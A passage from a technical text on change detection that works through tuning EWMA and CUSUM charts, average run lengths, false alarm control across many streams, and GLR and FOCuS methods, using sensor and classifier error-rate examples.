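A λ that is too small delays detection of a large shift by an observation or two, while one that is too large can delay detection of a small shift by a hundred or more, so it is safer to aim too low, as with the reference value of a CUSUM. Lucas and Saccucci noted that the literature of their day often suggested values between 0.25 and 0.5, which suit a 2σ shift. Advice has since moved down a little, and *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives 0.15 to 0.25 as the typical range.

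Several combinations of λ and L in an ARL table can meet the same target, so it helps to compare them all. In a SAS manual example, the target is an ARL0 of 90 and an ARL1 of 9 at a 1σ shift. The manual's choice, λ = 0.5 with L = 2.5, gives 91 and 8.3. In the same table, λ = 0.1 with L = 2.5 gives 223 and 8.75, so it also meets the target and produces fewer than half as many false alarms.

Raising ARL0 from 500 to 5,000 increases the smallest possible ARL1 at a 1σ shift only from 10.2 to 15.2. Lorden's formula for the CUSUM predicts nearly the same increase, log(10)/0.5 = 4.6 observations. For the sound sensor, false alarms would come every three and a half days instead of every eight hours, and the chart would detect the worn bearing five minutes later. The extra observations matter more where each one is slow or expensive to collect, and the current international standard, ISO's *Control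 charts* (2024), particularly recommends the EWMA chart for those conditions.

In 1986, Hunter proposed choosing λ differently, by finding the value that minimizes one-step forecast errors on past data. Lucas and Saccucci disagreed, because a chart has to guard against future shifts, which past data may not contain. Their objection is strongest for a stable stream of independent observations. The best forecast there is the average of all the data so far, so Hunter's method would push λ towards 0, and the chart would hardly react to new data. The method makes more sense when the mean wanders constantly and the purpose is to adjust the process.

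### An estimate of the current mean

The EWMA also gives a running estimate of the current mean, in the units of the data, which helps whoever responds to an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with a baseline mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh observation. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the chart signals at the tenth observation, when the EWMA is 55.1.

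At the moment of the alarm, this estimate is a poor guide to the size of the shift, because the EWMA has only just crossed a limit whose position the user chose. In the 19-point example, the estimate at any upward alarm is above 1.134, even if the true shift is 0.5σ. For large shifts, the estimate tends to be too low. After a shift of 5σ, a chart with λ = 0.25 often raises its alarm at the first observation, when the EWMA has on average moved only a quarter of the way to the new mean.

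The estimate improves if the chart keeps running for a while. Five observations after the alarm in the textbook example, the EWMA is 56.5. The estimate never becomes exact, because the EWMA's standard deviation settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). For λ = 0.2 this is a third of σ, or about 1.7 in this example.

### An EWMA for an error stream

For a classifier's error stream, the EWMA is a recent error rate. The baseline error rate p₀ also fixes the standard deviation, so the chart needs no separate estimate of it. The upper limit is

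p₀ + L√(p₀(1 − p₀) · λ/(2 − λ)),

with the extra factor 1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ under the root for exact limits. Ross and colleagues built a drift detector, ECDD, on this chart. Their formula is right in the running text, but their step-by-step listing leaves out the square root of p₀(1 − p₀). At an error rate of 10%, anyone who copies the listing gets 0.09 instead of 0.3, and limits less than a third as wide as they should be.

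The values of L in the tables above do not carry over, because they assume normal data. Take p₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, with the L of 2.962 that gives normal data an ARL0 of 500. The upper limit is 0.396. If the EWMA is at 0.1, one wrong prediction lifts it to 0.28 and a second one straight after lifts it to 0.424, so two errors in a row are enough for an alarm. False alarms come roughly every 150 predictions. If the baseline error rate is below 3%, the limit is lower than 0.2, and every single error raises an alarm. (The lower limit is below zero in both cases, so the chart cannot react to an improvement.)

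L therefore has to depend on the error rate. Ross and colleagues used simulation to find the right L for many error rates, then fitted a formula to the results for each of three values of ARL0. These formulas need checking before use. For an ARL0 of 400, λ = 0.2 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives L = 3.9 and a limit of 0.14. A single error raises the EWMA to at least 0.2, which is above the limit, so the chart gives a false alarm every 100 predictions on average instead of every 400. At an error rate of 10%, the formula for an ARL0 of 400 gives L = 3.4, while the one for 1,000 gives L = 1.9. The L for 1,000 should be the larger of the two, because fewer false alarms require a higher limit.

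A smaller λ reduces the problem and suits the small shifts that are typical of error streams. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the EWMA is 0.1, so the rise is only half a standard deviation. With λ = 0.01, the EWMA averages over about 200 predictions and its standard deviation is 0.021, so the rise is 2.4 standard deviations. A single error then moves the EWMA by at most 0.01, and the distribution of the EWMA is close to normal, though still slightly skewed towards high values.

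## Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold determines how often a chart raises false alarms, so choosing one starts with how many the people responding to them will accept. Suppose a technician accepts one unnecessary trip every 30 days to check a working sensor. At one reading a minute, the chart needs an ARL0 of 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 readings. The next step is to find the threshold h that gives this ARL0 and check the resulting detection delay.

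SAS lists two other ways to design a CUSUM. Economic design means choosing the settings that minimise the long-run average cost, which requires putting a cost on each false alarm and each hour of delay. The second method sets the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed shift, as in an ordinary hypothesis test. SAS warns that a chart may not achieve the requested probabilities, because a CUSUM never ends by accepting that the process is at its baseline, and advises checking the average run lengths.

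### Siegmund's approximation

For an upward CUSUM on independent normal data, Bourazas gives a formula by the statistician David Siegmund:

ARL0 ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

Siegmund replaced the sum, which moves in jumps, with a continuous random motion that has the same drift and variance. The average time this motion takes to reach a level has an exact solution. A continuous path meets the threshold exactly, but the real sum jumps past it and something similar happens at zero, so the constant 1.166 corrects for both.

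With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b and 2kb are both 6.166. Since e^6.166 is 476.3, the formula gives (476.3 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5 = 938. The value for a two-sided chart is half that, 469.

The same formula gives the ARL1. A shift of δ adds δ to every deviation, which has the same effect as replacing k with k − δ. For a 1σ shift, k − δ is −0.5, and the ARL1 is (e^(−6.166) + 6.166 − 1)/0.5 = 10.3. The two-sided chart has the same ARL1 because the downward chart almost never raises an alarm after an upward shift.

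SAS computed these run lengths by a more accurate numerical method. For upward charts with k = 0.5, the two compare as follows:

| h | ARL0, SAS | ARL0, Siegmund | ARL1 at 1σ, SAS | ARL1 at 1σ, Siegmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117.6 | 118.6 | 6.40 | 6.36 |
| 4 | 335.4 | 338.1 | 8.38 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 930.9 | 938.2 | 10.38 | 10.34 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 2,573 | 12.37 | 12.33 |

For the two-sided chart with h = 5, SAS gives an in-control average run length of 465, and Siegmund's approximation gives 469. The approximation gets worse as k grows. It is 6% too high at k = 1 and h = 2.5, and 20% too high at k = 1.5 and h = 1.5. Douglas Hawkins later published another simple approximation that is typically accurate to within 3%.

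The formula is also a quick check on printed tables. For k = 0.25 and h = 6, SAS prints a one-sided ARL0 of 350.80, but the formula gives 251. The two-sided table on the same page lists 125.40, which is half of 250.80, so the first digit of 350.80 is a misprint.

### Why rarer false alarms cost so little

For a two-sided ARL0 of 43,200, each side needs an ARL0 of 86,400. With k = 0.5, the formula becomes e^b − b − 1 = 43,200, which gives b = 10.67 and h = 9.5. The ARL1 at 1σ is then about 19, so on the sound sensor the chart detects the worn bearing after about 19 minutes on average. A Shewhart chart with the same ARL0 has its limits at 4.23σ and takes about 27 hours.

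False alarms are about 90 times rarer than at h = 5, but the delay has not quite doubled. With no change, the sum can reach the threshold only through a chance run of high values, so each extra unit of h multiplies the ARL0 by a factor that approaches e^(2k) as h grows, or about 2.7 for k = 0.5. After a shift, the sum drifts upward, so each extra unit adds only about 1/(δ − k) observations to the delay, here 2. In SAS's figures, going from h = 5 to h = 6 multiplies the ARL0 by 2.74 and adds 1.99 observations to the ARL1.

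The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the ARL0, as in Lorden's bound. The logarithm of 92 is 4.5, and at two observations per unit, that gives the 9 extra minutes. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, also found a straight line when they simulated a CUSUM for a shift of 0.5σ and plotted its delay against the logarithm of the ARL0, but with a slope of 8 observations per unit instead of 2. With k = 0.25, raising the two-sided ARL0 from 469 to 43,200 increases the delay at 0.5σ from 31 observations to 66.

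The threshold in Lorden's proof, the logarithm of the required ARL0, is easy to calculate but higher than necessary. For a one-sided ARL0 of 86,400, it gives h = 11.4 when 9.5 would be enough. The higher threshold makes the actual ARL0 more than six times the required value and increases the time to detect the worn bearing from 19 minutes to 23.

### Markov chains and integral equations

In 1972, D. Brook and D. A. Evans published a method that works for any distribution of the data. It uses the fact that a CUSUM's next value depends only on its current value and the next observation.

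A toy chart for an error stream shows the steps. The sum goes up by 1 for each wrong prediction and down by 1 for each correct one, never falls below zero, and raises an alarm on reaching 3. Before the alarm it can only be at 0, 1 or 2. Let L₀, L₁ and L₂ be the average number of predictions until the alarm from each of these values. At an error rate of 10%,

L₀ = 1 + 0.9L₀ + 0.1L₁
L₁ = 1 + 0.9L₀ + 0.1L₂
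L₂ = 1 + 0.9L₁.

Each equation adds 1, for the next prediction, to the average wait from wherever the sum lands. The last equation has no term for an error because an error at 2 ends the run. The solution is L₀ = 1,020, L₁ = 1,010 and L₂ = 910, so a chart that starts at 0 has an ARL0 of 1,020. With 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.1 and 0.9, the same equations give an average of 44 predictions to detect a rise in the error rate to 30%.

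The matrix R holds the probabilities of moving from each value to every value without an alarm, and the average run lengths are (I − R)⁻¹ times a column of ones, where I is the identity matrix. This result is exact for the toy chart. With normal data, the statistic can fall anywhere between its limits, so the method approximates by dividing this range into cells and treating every value in a cell as the cell's midpoint. The probability of moving from cell j to cell k is then the probability that the next observation moves the statistic from the midpoint of j into k.

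Lucas and Saccucci computed their EWMA tables this way. Too few cells give an inaccurate result. For the chart with λ = 0.25 and L = 3, three cells give an ARL0 of about 240 instead of 500. Lucas and Saccucci did the calculation with 51, 59, 67, 75 and 83 cells, fitted a curve to the five results, and used it to estimate the value for infinitely many cells. The results converged slowly for λ below 0.25.

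Page had already written down the continuous version of these equations in 1954. Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, states it for a sum of log-likelihood ratios that currently stands at x:

L(x) = 1 + L(0)F(−x) + ∫₀ʰ K(y − x)L(y) dy.

Here K is the probability density of a single increment and F is its cumulative distribution. The middle term accounts for a reset to zero, and the integral accounts for every other value below the threshold. Replacing the integral with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points again gives a set of linear equations, usually far fewer than the cell method needs. Polunchenko also shows that one computation can give both ARL0 and ARL1. Their equations can share the same matrix because the density of the increments after the change is e^z times the density before it.

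Few users need to program any of this. Sven Knoth's R package *spc* has a function that takes k and a target ARL0 and returns h. Another takes a target ARL0 and a target ARL1 and returns both k and h, which suits a user who knows how fast an alarm must come but not which shift to expect. For an ARL0 of 1,000 and a delay of 7 observations, the package's manual gives k = 0.65 and h = 4.06, taken from a 1960 table. The smallest shift that a one-sided CUSUM can detect this quickly is therefore about 1.3σ.

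### Simulation and bisection

Simulation can estimate ARL0 without equations. The user generates baseline data, runs the chart until it raises an alarm, records the run length, repeats this many times and averages the results. To find h, the user starts with one threshold that is too low and one that is too high, then in each round tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the h giving the target ARL0. Starting from 5 and 15, ten rounds narrow h to within 0.01. Reusing the same simulated data in every round prevents a higher threshold from appearing to have a shorter ARL0 by chance.

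The simulation takes a lot of computation because it needs many runs. When the stream has no change, the standard deviation of the run length is about as large as its mean, so an average over N runs has a relative error of about 1/√N. Halme and Koivunen used 5,000 runs for an ARL0 of 1,000, which gives an error of about 1.4%. For an error of 1% at an ARL0 of 43,200, one round of simulation takes 10,000 runs, or about 432 million observations.

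Because log(ARL0) is nearly linear in h, the user can simulate two low thresholds and extrapolate to a higher one. The line through the values for h = 5 and h = 6 in the table above reaches an ARL0 of 86,400 at h = 9.49, close to the 9.5 from Siegmund's formula.

When the data are counts or errors, only some ARL0 values are attainable. At alarm thresholds of 2, 3 and 4, the toy chart has ARL0 values of 110, 1,020 and 9,220 respectively. No threshold gives a value in between, so a bisection search for an ARL0 of exactly 5,000 will never finish.

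Simulation code can also contain errors that are hard to notice. Knoth and colleagues describe a 2011 paper on EWMA charts whose code lacked a statement for the lower limit, so the paper reported run lengths for a one-sided chart and derived the wrong limits from them. Its authors published corrected values in 2015. Testing new code on a chart with a known ARL0, such as the two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would catch this kind of mistake, because leaving out one side doubles the ARL0.

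### Fresh charts and long-running charts

All the delays above are *zero-state* values, for a shift that is present when the chart starts. A shift that arrives later finds the statistic somewhere other than its starting value. If the shift begins at observation τ and the alarm comes at observation T, the *conditional expected delay* is

D(τ) = E(T − τ + 1 | T ≥ τ),

the average delay among charts that have not already raised a false alarm. D(1) is the zero-state ARL1. As τ grows, D(τ) settles at a limit, the *steady-state* ARL1. Knoth and colleagues found that for most conventional charts it gets there quickly.

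A CUSUM's average detection delay is shorter in steady state than on a fresh chart, because the delay is longest when the sum starts at zero. Lucas and Saccucci compare a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to an EWMA with the same ARL0, λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856. For a 1σ shift, the CUSUM takes an average of 10.4 observations in the zero state and 9.62 in steady state. The EWMA takes 10.1 and 9.84, so it is faster than the CUSUM on a fresh chart but slower on one that has been running for a while.

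Lucas and Saccucci considered the difference between zero-state and steady-state detection delays unimportant for most practical purposes, and *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) likewise calls it negligible in many cases. That is fair for shifts near 1σ but less so for the tiny shifts of an error stream. A one-sided CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.1σ, with an ARL0 of 10,000, takes about 600 observations to detect that shift in the zero state and about 520 in steady state.

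The zero-state value is right when a fault may be present from the start, as after a repair or the release of a new model. The steady-state value suits a chart that has been running for weeks. The whole sequence D(τ) matters if the shift is likely to come soon after the start, or if the chart is unfamiliar, since it may do well only at τ = 1.

The conditional steady-state ARL, based on D(τ), leaves out every chart that has raised a false alarm before the shift. In practice, someone checks the process after a false alarm, finds nothing and restarts the chart. The *cyclical* steady-state ARL includes these restarts, and Lucas and Saccucci preferred it as closer to real use. The two versions differ little when false alarms are rare. Steady-state values are easy to get wrong, and *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (2021) identifies incorrect conditional values in two earlier papers.

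### What the average hides

With an ARL0 of 43,200, false alarms come every 30 days on average, but the intervals vary widely. When there is no change, run lengths follow a nearly *geometric* distribution, like the number of coin tosses until the first head. About 63% of them (1 − 1/e) are shorter than the ARL0. For the sound sensor, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 3 days and a 50% chance within 21 days, but also a 5% chance of none in 90 days. If the technician restarts the chart after each false alarm, 37% of months have none, 37% have one and 26% have two or more, so two in one month are no sign that the threshold is wrong.

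Page viewed the CUSUM as a series of sequential tests, which explains the pattern because each test is independent of the ones before. For the toy chart at a 10% error rate, a test has a 1 in 910 chance of ending in an alarm and lasts 1.12 predictions on average, and 910 × 1.12 gives the ARL0 of 1,020. Since every test has the same chance of ending in an alarm, the number of tests until the alarm is exactly geometric. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved a general version in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. For a large class of charts, including the CUSUM, the run length divided by its mean approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, as the ARL0 grows. They argue that a large ARL0 therefore describes the false alarm risk completely, because the mean determines the exponential distribution.

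Even when ARL0 is small, the time to a false alarm is close to geometrically distributed, except at the very start. The *spc* manual gives figures for an upward CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3, whose ARL0 is 118. Half of its false alarms come within 82 observations and 95% within 345, compared with 82 and 351 for a geometric distribution with the same mean. The earliest 5% come within 9 observations, compared with 6 for the geometric distribution, because the sum takes time to climb from zero.

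The chance of a false alarm within n observations is therefore about 1 − e^(−n/ARL0), and a user can design for this chance instead of the average. Keeping it at α requires an ARL0 of n/(−ln(1 − α)). *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) allows a 25% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations. Its chart, which monitors variance, needed an ARL0 of about 3,450 when the baseline variance was known, close to the formula's 3,476. If the technician wants at most a 5% chance of a wasted trip in 30 days, the ARL0 has to be about 842,000. This requires an h of 12.5 and gives a delay of 25 minutes.

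The same formula helps to interpret past alarms. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) used a chart with an ARL0 of about 180 measurements to monitor patients after heart attacks. With no change, 28% of patients should have had a false alarm within 60 measurements, but 39% of the survivors had an alarm. With a stricter threshold and an ARL0 of about 1,203, 5% were expected to have an alarm and 23% did. The paper concludes that potassium levels shift in survivors too. This is plausible, but a misjudged baseline or correlated measurements would also produce extra alarms.

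Some monitoring has a fixed end, such as a production run of 50 inspections. An ordinary ARL then makes little sense, because many runs end without an alarm. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses the *truncated* ARL, which counts a run of I inspections without an alarm as I + 1. The paper sets the truncated ARL to I when there is no change. A chart set this way rarely gives a false alarm, although the paper says it signals about once per run. With 50 inspections, the average is 50 out of a possible 51, so few runs can have early alarms. If false alarms are equally likely at every inspection, only about 4% of runs have one.

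### Many streams

False alarms add up across streams. A thousand streams, each with an ARL0 of 1,000, produce about one false alarm per time step. If a building owner puts the 30-day chart on 1,000 sound sensors, the technician gets about 33 false alarms a day. This average holds even if the streams are correlated, but correlated streams tend to give false alarms at the same time, so the technician gets few on some days and many on others.

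Because h grows roughly with the logarithm of the ARL0, raising it to allow for many sensors adds only a moderate delay. To get one false alarm in 30 days from all 1,000 sensors together, each needs an ARL0 of 43.2 million. With k = 0.5, this requires an h of 16.4, which increases the time to detect the worn bearing from 19 minutes to 33. At such a high threshold, the calculated ARL0 depends heavily on the assumption that the data are normally distributed, because it is determined by runs of readings that no one has ever observed.

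The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often changes occur. Suppose ten of the 1,000 sensors shift each month. With the original threshold, the technician gets about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones, so about 1% of alarms are real. With the higher threshold, ten out of eleven are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. Setting an ARL0 for each stream controls the number of false alarms in a period but not this proportion, as Halme and Koivunen point out.

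Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that charts with a finite ARL0 cannot control the false discovery rate at every time the user might stop. If no stream ever changes, a chart with a finite ARL0 will still eventually raise an alarm, which must be false. A user who stops at that first alarm therefore has a false discovery rate of 100%. A larger ARL0, such as 10,000, lengthens the average wait but doesn't lower that rate.

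*Error over patience* divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time, so the user sets an acceptable error rate for a planned duration. A false discovery rate of 5% over an expected 30 days of one-minute readings allows an error of 0.05/43,200 per minute. With no real changes, the first alarm from any stream must then take at least 43,200/0.05 = 864,000 minutes on average, or 600 days. The proposed procedure lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence at once, so a stream with moderate evidence can join an alarm already justified by others.

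Identifying which streams changed takes more evidence than detecting that at least one did. If detection is enough, the user can add up the CUSUMs of all the streams and raise one alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Halme and Koivunen note that this also works when the change reaches the affected streams at different times.

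## Choosing a chart when the size of the shift is unknown

The value of k or λ tunes a chart to one size of shift, which its users seldom know in advance. They have to judge how much worse the chart would perform if they guess wrong, and whether a more elaborate chart is worth the extra work. These judgments matter much more than the choice between a CUSUM and an EWMA.

### CUSUM or EWMA

The two charts that Lucas and Saccucci compared at 1σ, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 and an EWMA with λ = 0.133, both have an ARL0 of 465 and suit a shift of that size. Over a wider range of shifts, their average delays are:

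| Shift | EWMA, zero-state | CUSUM, zero-state | EWMA, steady-state | CUSUM, steady-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 116 | 139 | 114 | 137 |
| 0.5σ | 33.3 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| 1σ | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.84 | 9.62 |
| 2σ | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.68 |
| 3σ | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.38 |

The EWMA is faster at detecting shifts smaller than the one both charts are tuned for, and the CUSUM is faster at detecting larger ones. For shifts of 1σ or more, the charts differ by at most about a third of an observation. The EWMA detects a 0.25σ shift 23 observations sooner, but this lead has more to do with tuning than with the type of chart. By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and the same ARL0 detects that shift in about 92 observations, and it takes only an observation or two longer to detect a 1σ shift.

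Lucas and Saccucci concluded that the two charts hardly differ in practice and advised users to stay with whichever one they already run. Srivastava and Wu's 1993 paper *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures* found the EWMA less efficient than either the CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It studied a continuous random motion in the limit of very large ARL0 and measured the delay on a chart that has been running for a long time. This result agrees with the steady-state columns of the table, where the CUSUM detects shifts of 1σ or more sooner.

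The EWMA also has a weakness, called *inertia*, that mostly doesn't show in these averages. Because it is a single average, low readings just before an upward shift hold it down afterwards. Suppose the EWMA in the table, which has limits at ±0.762, is at its lower limit when the mean rises by 2σ. Each new reading replaces 13.3% of the old average, so the EWMA moves on average to −0.39, −0.08, 0.20, 0.44, 0.65 and 0.83, and crosses the upper limit at the sixth reading. From the baseline mean, it would have crossed at the fourth.

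Lucas and Saccucci computed the EWMA's average worst-case delay as 13.3 observations for a 1σ shift and 6.25 for a 2σ shift. The CUSUM's worst-case delay is no longer than its zero-state delay, because low readings go into the separate downward sum and cannot push the upward sum below zero. That delay averages 10.4 observations at 1σ and 4.01 at 2σ.

A small λ makes inertia worse. With λ = 0.05 and L = 2.615, the same 2σ shift takes nine readings to detect if the EWMA starts at the far limit and five if it starts at the mean. Lucas and Saccucci called the worst case highly unlikely. They are right for a shift at a random moment, since the EWMA is more than two of its own standard deviations below the mean only about 2% of the time. But some faults do not come at random moments. If a failing part first lowers the readings and then raises them, the EWMA will be below the mean each time the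 rise begins.

### What a wrong guess costs

The table below gives the average delay of three upward CUSUMs, calculated with Siegmund's formula. All have an ARL0 of 1,000.

| Shift | k = 0.25, h = 8.6 | k = 0.5, h = 5.1 | k = 1, h = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 31 | 39 | 80 |
| 1σ | 12.1 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2σ | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 3σ | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

A chart designed for a 2σ shift takes 49 observations longer to detect a 0.5σ shift than a chart designed for 0.5σ. If the true shift is 2σ, the chart designed for 0.5σ takes about two observations longer than the one designed for 2σ. For the sound sensor, these delays are 49 minutes and about 2 minutes. The chart with k = 0.5 is never much slower than the fastest of the three, which helps explain why it is the usual default.

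The delay caused by a wrong guess about the shift's size grows as false alarms become rarer. The sound sensor's 30-day chart, with k = 0.5, takes about 19 minutes to detect a shift of 1σ but about 27 hours to detect one of 0.25σ, or half a decibel.

### Adding a limit or a second CUSUM

The protection against large shifts that takes the least computation is to add Shewhart limits on the individual readings to the EWMA or CUSUM chart. This needs no extra memory and one more comparison per reading. Lucas and Saccucci recommend limits of 4.0σ to 4.5σ for an EWMA with an ARL0 of 500. These are wider than on an ordinary Shewhart chart because the extra limits add false alarms. Normally distributed in-control readings fall outside ±4σ about once in 15,800 observations, so adding 4σ limits lowers an ARL0 of 465 to about 450 at worst, while 3σ limits could lower it to about 206.

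In return, the chart usually detects a large shift on the first reading. After a shift of 5σ, that reading exceeds the 4σ limit 84% of the time, but it pushes a newly started EWMA with λ = 0.133 over its own limit only 23% of the time.

Lucas and Saccucci also suggest the added limit as a guard against inertia, but it works only for large shifts. After a 2σ shift, each reading has a 2% chance of exceeding 4σ, so the added limit does little for an EWMA that was near the opposite control limit when the shift began. On a stream with occasional wild readings, the added limit also sets off an alarm at each one.

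A second CUSUM with a smaller k helps detect small shifts. Each additional CUSUM stores one more number, or two if the chart is two-sided, and does one more update per reading. Running more CUSUMs also produces more false alarms. If three CUSUMs each have an ARL0 of 1,000, their combined ARL0 is at least about 333. The actual figure is higher because the same run of high readings often sets off more than one of them.

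To guarantee a combined ARL0 of 1,000, each of the three CUSUMs in the table would need an ARL0 of 3,000. The average delay would then be at most 40 observations at 0.5σ, 12.6 at 1σ, 3.9 at 2σ and 2.1 at 3σ. These delays are hardly better than those of the single chart with k = 0.5, so three CUSUMs are not worth using at this ARL0 and over this range of shifts.

Running two CUSUMs together is worthwhile when false alarms must be rare and the shift could be very small. On the sound sensor, an upward CUSUM with k = 0.125 can be added to the one with k = 0.5, with both thresholds raised so that the pair gives no more false alarms than the single chart did. The time to detect a 0.25σ shift then falls from 27 hours to about 4, and the delay at 1σ increases by less than two minutes.

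### Testing every size of shift at once

The *generalized likelihood ratio* (GLR) test estimates the size of the shift from the data instead of requiring a guess in advance. For every possible starting time, it estimates the shift from the observations since then and calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that estimate. For normal data with a known baseline and unit variance, the best estimate for the last w observations is their average deviation from the baseline. If S is the sum of those w deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is S²/(2w). The test statistic is the largest of these values over all w.

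The sound sensor's earlier readings of 92, 95, 90 and 93 have deviations of 1σ, 2.5σ, 0 and 1.5σ. In units of σ, the sums S over the last w = 1, 2, 3 and 4 readings are 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 5, which give S²/(2w) values of 1.13, 0.56, 2.67 and 3.13. The value for all four readings is the largest, so the test estimates that the shift began with the first reading and that its size is 5/4 = 1.25σ, or 2.5 decibels.

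The GLR test needs a higher threshold than a CUSUM on the same log-likelihood scale, because it uses the same data to find the best-fitting shift and to test for it. With no change, S²/(2w) averages 0.5 for every w, whereas the log-likelihood ratio for a fixed shift averages less than zero. Researchers usually find the threshold by simulation. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* did so for an ARL0 of 100,000.

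Computation was the bigger obstacle for a long time, because the test has no simple recursion like the one for Page's CUSUM. The usual shortcut is to test only starting times for the shift that fall within a recent window.

*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022), a tutorial on the trade-off between computation and performance, gives the required length of this window as log(ARL0)/KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the smallest shift of interest. For an ARL0 of 43,200, that is about 85 readings at 0.5σ and about 2,100 at 0.1σ. The user still has to guess the smallest shift, but a bad guess now mainly means extra computation or, if the window is too short, missed small shifts.

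Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, found a way to run the full test without a window. Their algorithm, FOCuS, starts from Page's recursion on the log-likelihood scale and treats the size of the shift, μ, as a variable:

Qₙ(μ) = max(0, Qₙ₋₁(μ) + μ(zₙ − μ/2)).

FOCuS treats the CUSUM statistic as a function of the post-change mean μ and updates the whole function with each observation. For any one value of μ, the function gives an ordinary CUSUM statistic, and its maximum over μ is the GLR statistic.

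The update is possible because each starting time contributes one quadratic curve in μ, and few of these curves matter. After the four readings, the curves for upward shifts are:

- 5μ − 2μ² for a start at the first reading
- 4μ − 1.5μ² for a start at the second
- 1.5μ − μ² for a start at the third
- 1.5μ − 0.5μ² for a start at the fourth

The curve for the third reading lies below the one for the fourth at every positive μ. Every later reading will add the same amount to both, so the third reading's curve will always be lower, and FOCuS deletes it. Of the remaining curves, the first reading's is highest for μ up to 2, the second's from 2 to 2.5, and the fourth's from 2.5 to 3, where it reaches zero.

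For each surviving curve, the algorithm stores three numbers: the starting time, the running total of the data at that time, and the value of μ at which the curve becomes the highest. Updating the list takes constant work on average. Finding the highest point takes work proportional to the number of curves, which grows with the logarithm of the stream's length. Romano and colleagues estimate that the millionth reading requires checking about 15 quadratic curves, and their program processed a million readings in less than a second on an ordinary computer. The constant-time version from 2023 also avoids checking most of the curves.

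They also proved that the result is the same as running a moving-average chart for every window length at once. A fixed window, like a fixed k, works well only for some shift sizes. In one of their simulations, a window of 50 observations quickly detected a shift of 1σ but missed one of 0.2σ. The average of 50 readings has a standard deviation of 0.14σ, and the smaller shift moved the average by only 1.4 times that amount.

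*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes free R and Python packages that extend the method to counts, error streams and several other kinds of data. For a classifier with a known error rate of 10%, the user no longer has to decide whether to look for a rise to 15% or to 20%. The method is less attractive for monitoring several measurements at once, because the computation per reading grows roughly as log(n)ᵈ for d measurements. At the millionth reading, log(n)ᵈ is about 14 for one measurement and 2,600 for three.

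### Estimating the shift along the way

An *adaptive CUSUM* keeps Page's recursion but replaces the fixed shift with a running estimate. Ross Sparks proposed one in 2000 that estimates the shift with an EWMA. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, use the average of the w readings before the current one. With w = 2 and the same four deviations (1, 2.5, 0 and 1.5), the estimate before the third reading is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75. The third reading adds 1.75 × (0 − 0.875) = −1.53, so the sum stays at zero. The next estimate is (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25, and the fourth reading adds 1.25 × (1.5 − 0.625) = 1.09.

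Estimating the shift without the current reading keeps false alarms under control, because the estimate is fixed before that reading arrives and cannot be fitted to it. Xie and colleagues proved that a threshold of log(ARL0) then guarantees the required ARL0, as it does for a known shift.

Noise in the estimated shift slows the chart down. After a shift of δ, a CUSUM designed for the true shift rises by δ²/2 per reading on average, while one that estimates the shift from a window of w readings rises by δ²/2 − 1/(2w). For a 1σ shift, a window of 5 reduces the average rise by a fifth. For a 0.5σ shift, the same window reduces it by four fifths, and a window of 4 or less eliminates it.

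A long window avoids this loss but delays the first useful estimate. The best length is roughly √(2·log(ARL0))/δ², which for an ARL0 of 43,200 is about 5 readings at 1σ and 18 at 0.5σ. These windows are much shorter than the GLR test needs, because estimating a shift takes less data than proving that one has happened. But the best length again depends on the unknown shift, so Xie and colleagues propose running every window length from 1 to some maximum W in parallel and raising the threshold to log(W × ARL0), an increase of 2.7 for W = 15.

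In their simulations with a shift of 1σ, a GLR test with a window of 30 readings detected the change faster than either version of the adaptive chart, but a window of 10 made the test much slower. At 0.5σ the GLR test had no advantage, and at 0.3σ it was clearly worse. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs. The comparison did not include FOCuS, which has no window. It also overstates the computation the GLR test needs for normal data. Wang and Xie point out that the work per reading in that case grows with the window length w, not with w².

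The adaptive CUSUM is now mainly useful for data that FOCuS does not cover. It needs only a formula for the distribution after the change and a way to estimate the unknown parameters. For example, Xie and colleagues tried it on a change from a Laplace distribution to a normal one.

### Charts built out of other charts

Knoth and colleagues recomputed several published comparisons involving compound charts, which feed the output of one chart into another, and found no reason to use any of these charts.

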